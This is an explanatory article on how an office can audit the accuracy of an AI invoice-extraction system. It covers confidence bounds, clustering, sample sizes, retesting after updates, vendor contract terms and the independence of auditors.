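A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If each field has a probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

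upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

If an audit finds no errors in 3,000 fields, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.1%, which is just enough to support a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy. Supporting DigiParser's 0.05% error rate for invoices would take about 6,000 fields without an error.

Errors on one invoice often have a common cause, however, so ten fields from the same page give less information than ten from different pages. The factor by which this clustering reduces the information in a sample is the design effect, the same one that shrank a panel of similar readers to a few effective votes. For m fields per invoice with a correlation of ρ between their errors:

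design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 3,000 fields come from 300 ten-field invoices and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The sample is equivalent to about 810 independent fields, and the upper limit rises to about 0.37%. The office can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, so it has to use earlier results or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, if one field on an invoice is wrong, all ten are. The correlation is then 1, the sample is equivalent to 300 independent fields, and the upper limit is about 1%, the same as the clerk's error rate.

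Lido says 100 records are enough to detect meaningful differences. At the clerk's error rate of 1%, 100 ten-field invoices would contain about ten errors. Even if errors did not cluster, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which includes the AI system's rate of 0.6%. A sample of that size could expose a terrible system, but it could not establish whether the clerk or the AI system is more accurate.

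Comparing two error rates takes more fields than estimating one. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent fields needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 1% and 0.6%, n is about 7,800 fields. The 300-invoice test above had only 3,000. Even if errors were independent, two equally accurate workers would show a gap as large as 30 errors to 18 about 8% of the time. With a design effect of 3.7, the office would need about 29,000 fields from 2,900 invoices, or nearly three weeks of the desk's work.

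The office may need fewer fields if it gives the clerk and the AI system the same invoices, because fields that both get wrong don't affect the difference between their error rates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they share about 31 errors in 10,000 fields, and the office needs about 4,800 fields instead of 7,800, before allowing for clustering. If their errors are independent, using the same invoices barely reduces the number of fields needed, though it still makes the comparison fairer.

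Testing a claim of a large improvement takes a much smaller sample. Telling the clerk's 1% from an advertised 0.1% takes about 1,100 independent fields per side. With the same design effect, that is about 390 invoices, or two days' work. The office can also test the advertised rate without comparing it with the clerk's. A system that really gets 0.1% of fields wrong should make about three errors in 3,000 fields, and would make seven or more only about 3% of the time if errors are independent. Seven errors would therefore be good evidence against the claim if they were on seven different invoices, but not if they were all on one smudged page.

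### Retesting and contract terms

A test result applies to the version tested. The order against Workado requires evidence that is sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quality and quantity. CyberScoop takes this to mean that the company must repeat its tests and keep up with newer models whenever it makes a claim. An office has the same reason to retest when the model, prompt, OCR software or file format changes.

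The retest can be small if the office has saved the old output. Suppose the old and new versions differ in 30 of 3,000 fields, and one of them is right in each of the 30. A reviewer finds that the old version is right in 22 and the new version in 8. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the office has good reason to suspect that the update reduced accuracy. The evidence would be much weaker if most of the 22 fields were on one invoice. The retest should also include fresh invoices, since the vendor may have tuned the new version on the old ones.

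Counting outputs can miss differences that comparing them would reveal. In the monitoring data that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between visits kept exactly the same length.

Vendors may also change a model without telling anyone, so the office should check a random sample of unflagged fields every week. If an update raised the silent error rate to 5%, a sample of 100 fields would have over a 99% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.5%, that chance would be 39%, so it would take months of weekly samples to detect such a small change.

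The contract should make this testing possible. Kelley Drye suggests that the terms of the Pieces settlement can double as questions for vendors. They include known limitations, uses that make errors more likely, and whatever a customer needs in order to monitor for patterns of inaccuracy. For the invoice desk, the contract could require the vendor to:

- define the accuracy figure, including its denominator, coverage and any human correction
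- disclose whether its own staff or contractors read or change the output
- give notice of model changes, and keep the old version available until the office has retested
- let the office export every output with its confidence score and model version
- accept a maximum silent error rate on the office's own documents, with a refund or a right to leave if the system exceeds it.

The last term needs to specify the sample size. Otherwise the vendor can dismiss a bad month as chance, and the office can demand a refund over three invoices that were wrong by chance.

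### Who should do the audit

A vendor auditing its own system has an interest in the result, as does a manager who has already promised savings from the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm's audit would therefore get a poor grade if it relied on logs the vendor controls, however independent the firm's staff are.

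Self-review ranks lowest on the scale for control. Review by another team with the same boss ranks next, followed by review by a separate firm that the audited company pays. Review by an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access, ranks highest. For a small office buying invoice software, an experienced clerk from another department may be independent enough, if the clerk's job does not depend on the result. The office can easily improve the evidence by saving its own copy of each output as it arrives.

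An AI auditor can check every invoice instead of a sample, but if it uses the vendor's model or a closely related one, it may repeat the errors it is supposed to find. Suppose that for 90% of the AI system's 60 errors, the auditor gives the same wrong value because of a shared cause. It would miss those 54 errors, and even if it found the other six, the measured error rate would be 0.06% instead of 0.6%.

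Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same 90%, a beta factor of 0.9, for an auditor from the same model family. They calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed both the 90% and the chance that the human team reports a fault, so the 5.9% is an illustration of the danger rather than a measurement. An office can measure how many errors its own AI auditor catches by giving it invoices on which people have already found the system's errors.

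### Vendors' objections

An office can reduce the cost of an audit by running the AI system alongside its clerks for three weeks, since the clerks have to enter those invoices anyway. A reviewer then checks only the fields where the clerk and the system differ, plus 500 where they agree. If they differ on 1.5% of 29,000 fields, the reviewer has about 930 fields to check. At two minutes each, this takes about 31 hours and costs less than $1,000 at $30 an hour, plus the vendor's fee for the trial. Checking all 29,000 fields from scratch at 30 seconds each would take about 240 hours, and vendors could reasonably object to that expense. A very small office may find even the shorter audit too expensive, and could settle for a test that would detect only a large gap.

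Confidentiality is a problem for both sides. Invoices contain bank details and prices, and the vendor may not want competitors to learn where its system fails. The office can sign a confidentiality agreement, require the vendor to delete the documents afterwards, or run the software on its own computers if the vendor allows it. Replacing real names and account numbers with invented ones protects suppliers, but clean replacement text can make a smudged invoice easier to read. The Texas settlement is a useful precedent for protecting the vendor's secrets because it let Pieces have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead of disclosing what they mean. A vendor that keeps its model's design secret should still disclose how it counted errors.

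Vendors also say, correctly, that they can't promise an error rate on documents they have never seen. For the same reason, the accuracy figures on their websites don't guarantee the same accuracy on a customer's documents. A careful vendor could publish separate error rates for clear invoices, poor scans and handwriting, with the number of documents tested for each, and agree to a contractual limit only after a trial on the customer's own documents. If those documents later change, for example because a new supplier sends photographs, both sides can recalculate the expected error rate from the results for each type.
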